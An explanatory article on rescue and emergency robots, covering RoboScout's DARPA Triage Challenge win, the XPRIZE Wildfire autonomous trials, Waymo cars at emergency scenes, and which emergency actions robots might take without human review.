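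RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize with drones and three robot dogs. In one scenario, a tornado had struck an outdoor market and left 54 simulated casualties. Some were trapped in cellars or slumped in cars, and others wandered, asking for help. Fabbretti reports that medics with the machines found all the casualties, while medics without them found about half.

Such a large difference is plausible because drones can cover open ground and robot dogs can enter cellars before a medic gets there. How much of the difference is due to the robots depends on whether both groups of medics had the same amount of time, the same number of people and an equally unfamiliar site. The medics and robots also worked together, so the result doesn't show how well the robots would have done alone. Fabbretti adds that the robots needed human supervision for about 40% of their routes. This figure may simply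 reflect the rule that rewarded teams for at least 60% autonomy, rather than what RoboScout's robots needed.

### What a score reveals about patients

In the exercise with medics, the share of severely injured casualties treated in time counted for 20% of the score. Finding casualties and sorting them quickly counted for 25% each, and two measures of evacuation counted for 15% each. Teams got 15 bonus points if their machines ran autonomously at least 60% of the time, although autonomy helps a patient only if it frees a medic.

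The share of casualties treated in time shows whether help arrived within the limits that DARPA chose. It is not a survival rate, because a simulated casualty "expires" at a time set in the scenario's script, and the actor does not get worse if a medic applies a tourniquet badly.

Finding more people saves lives only if somebody can treat them. Suppose 14 of the 54 casualties need urgent care, and the medics find 7 of them without robots and all 14 with them. Two medics who need three minutes per patient can treat 20 people in half an hour, so the robots double the number of urgent patients treated. If each patient takes ten minutes, the medics can treat only six people either way, and the robots help only by showing them which six to treat.

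The minimum standard for a prize was also modest, since a team could win the test for finding casualties after locating just 60% of them. At the tornado site, that would leave about 22 people undiscovered. This may be a reasonable standard for research, but a rescue service needs to know how many people the robot missed and where they were.

### Which triage errors a medic can correct

A medic examines each patient before treating them, so a wrong reading rarely leads directly to the wrong treatment. But nobody reviews the order of the patient list before the medic goes to the first person on it, leaving everyone else to wait.

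| Error | When a medic can correct it | What it has cost by then |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a casualty where there is none | On arrival | The walk, for everyone still waiting |
| Marks a minor injury as urgent | On arrival | The walk and a short examination |
| Marks a severe bleed as non-urgent | When the medic reaches that person | Possibly the patient's life |
| Misses a person completely | Only if someone else searches there | Possibly the patient's life |
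| Gives the wrong evacuation priority | Until the vehicle leaves | A place in the first vehicle |

Suppose a robot's software ranks ten injured people for one medic, who spends three minutes on each. The tenth person waits 27 minutes. A person bleeding from a major artery can die in about five minutes, so if the software wrongly ranks that person last, the medic will find the error too late. A false alarm at the top of the list that wastes one minute is much less harmful, although ten of them would waste ten minutes.

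The software should therefore mark a possible severe bleed as urgent even when the probability is fairly low. The competition's equal penalties gave teams little reason to do this. The software should also show the medic which people it couldn't assess properly, instead of listing them as non-urgent. A second robot can re-examine the people at the bottom of the list while the medic works from the top.

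### Ranking patients and treating them

None of the robots in the Triage Challenge treated anyone. A robot that ranks patients can be useful even if it makes many errors, because a medic will examine each person before treating them. But if a robot makes an error while tightening a tourniquet or dragging someone from a car, it may injure the patient before a medic arrives.

Developers intend to have robots move and treat victims. RoboScout could later move victims to safety and attach sensors to them, according to Maryland Today's *robots to the rescue*. DARPA's *Surgical* announces a competition with $3.5 million in prizes for robots that assist with trauma surgery and eventually perform it independently. Another DARPA programme aims to develop robots that find and stop bleeding inside the body.

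RoboScout's win is weak evidence for any of these. Its software only has to recognise that a leg is bleeding badly to rank a casualty, whereas a robot that stops the bleeding also has to locate the wound precisely, apply the right force and notice if the patient has a broken bone. A buyer should treat a robot that gains such an ability as a new machine, even if the manufacturer delivers it as a software update.

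### Machines that put out fires themselves

The autonomous track of XPRIZE Wildfire tested machines that act on their own sensor readings. XPRIZE is a nonprofit that offers large awards for solving technical problems. This competition had $11 million in prizes across two tracks, and the other track was for detecting fires from space. Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE* follows the final in Alaska in June 2026.

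During an eight-hour trial, each team's machines had ten minutes to find and extinguish a dangerous controlled fire somewhere within 1,000 square kilometres, without attacking a decoy such as a barbecue or campfire. The software had to decide which fires to put out, and drones or robots had to deliver water or another suppressant. Volunteers stood by to put out any fire the machines missed.

The time limit gives teams a reason to avoid prior review. If the area were a square, a drone at its centre would have to fly about 22 kilometres to reach a corner. It would need to average 134 kilometres per hour even if it learned of the fire immediately, and about 149 if a person first took one minute to check the image.

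The decoys matter because most small fires outdoors are harmless. If 200 people in the area light campfires on a summer evening and the software ignores 95% of them, its drones will still attack ten. Each attack could hurt someone sitting by the fire. It also uses up suppressant, so the drones may have none left when a wildfire starts.

The trials ran into problems before the machines had much chance to confuse the two. Of the 29 teams that qualified, five reached the final, and two of those dropped out before the event. A third, a partnership of high-school students and drone companies, withdrew hours before its trial. Dryad, a German company, had to postpone because equipment arrived late.

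Anduril, a large American defence company, failed to detect either of its first two test fires. With less than two hours left, the judges let it choose whether to withdraw, demonstrate only its firefighting drones or make its third and last attempt. It chose to make the attempt. In September, XPRIZE (2026) announced that Anduril would receive $2.2 million and that nobody had won the grand prize.

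Two misses in a row can't support a claim that a system is reliable, but they don't prove it useless either, since a system that finds 78% of fires would still miss two in a row about 5% of the time. The machines in Alaska had to do more than those in the Triage Challenge, with less help. RoboScout's medics could make up for a poor reading, but nobody in Alaska could steer the system towards a fire it had missed.

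### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

Driverless cars, though not emergency robots, regularly come across emergencies and have to recognise that the usual traffic rules no longer apply. In late 2025, a Waymo robotaxi carried its passengers through a police stop in downtown Los Angeles, close to a suspect lying on the ground.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The earlier calculation for one operator and ten robots would predict such delays, even if each request was sensible.

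According to an official filing, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because it could let them drive past stopped school buses with flashing warning lights. As at an emergency scene, the car has to recognise a temporary signal that overrides the normal flow of traffic.

Under a California law called AB 1777, whose requirements took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can send a company the boundaries of an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This approach relies less on what the car perceives, so it works even if a car fails to recognize a fire hose. But two minutes is a long time for an ambulance to wait, and the instruction can't reach a car that has lost its connection.

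### Which emergency actions can go ahead without review

On this evidence, robots may search and report without review, but most actions that touch people or take away their chance of rescue still need a person's decision.

| Action | Without review? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Search an area | Yes | Limits on speed and distance hold in smoke, and the robot has a tested fallback for lost contact |
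| Add a possible casualty to the medics' map | Yes | A medic can correct a false report on arrival |
| Suggest whom to visit first | Yes, if casualties outnumber medics | Medics can change the order, and somebody eventually checks everyone |
| Declare an area empty | No | A single miss can end the search for a living person |
| Lead people to an exit | No | In the mock fire, people followed a robot that they had just seen fail |
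| Attack a suspected wildfire | Not yet | The trials don't show reliable detection, and people may be near the fire |
| Move or treat a casualty | No | The Triage Challenge banned contact, so it provides no evidence |

A rescue service should still test the permitted actions in its own drills, with its own radios and at night. It should hide some of the volunteers from both its staff and the robots, because otherwise it won't find out which people both would miss.

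The ban on treatment will be the hardest rule to defend. If a robot reaches a bleeding woman in a collapsed cellar and no medic can get there, pressing on the wound may be better than leaving her, even if the robot does it badly. Before a service allows this, the developer has to measure how often the robot presses in the wrong place and what harm that does, starting with tests on mannequins under rubble, in smoke and without a radio link.
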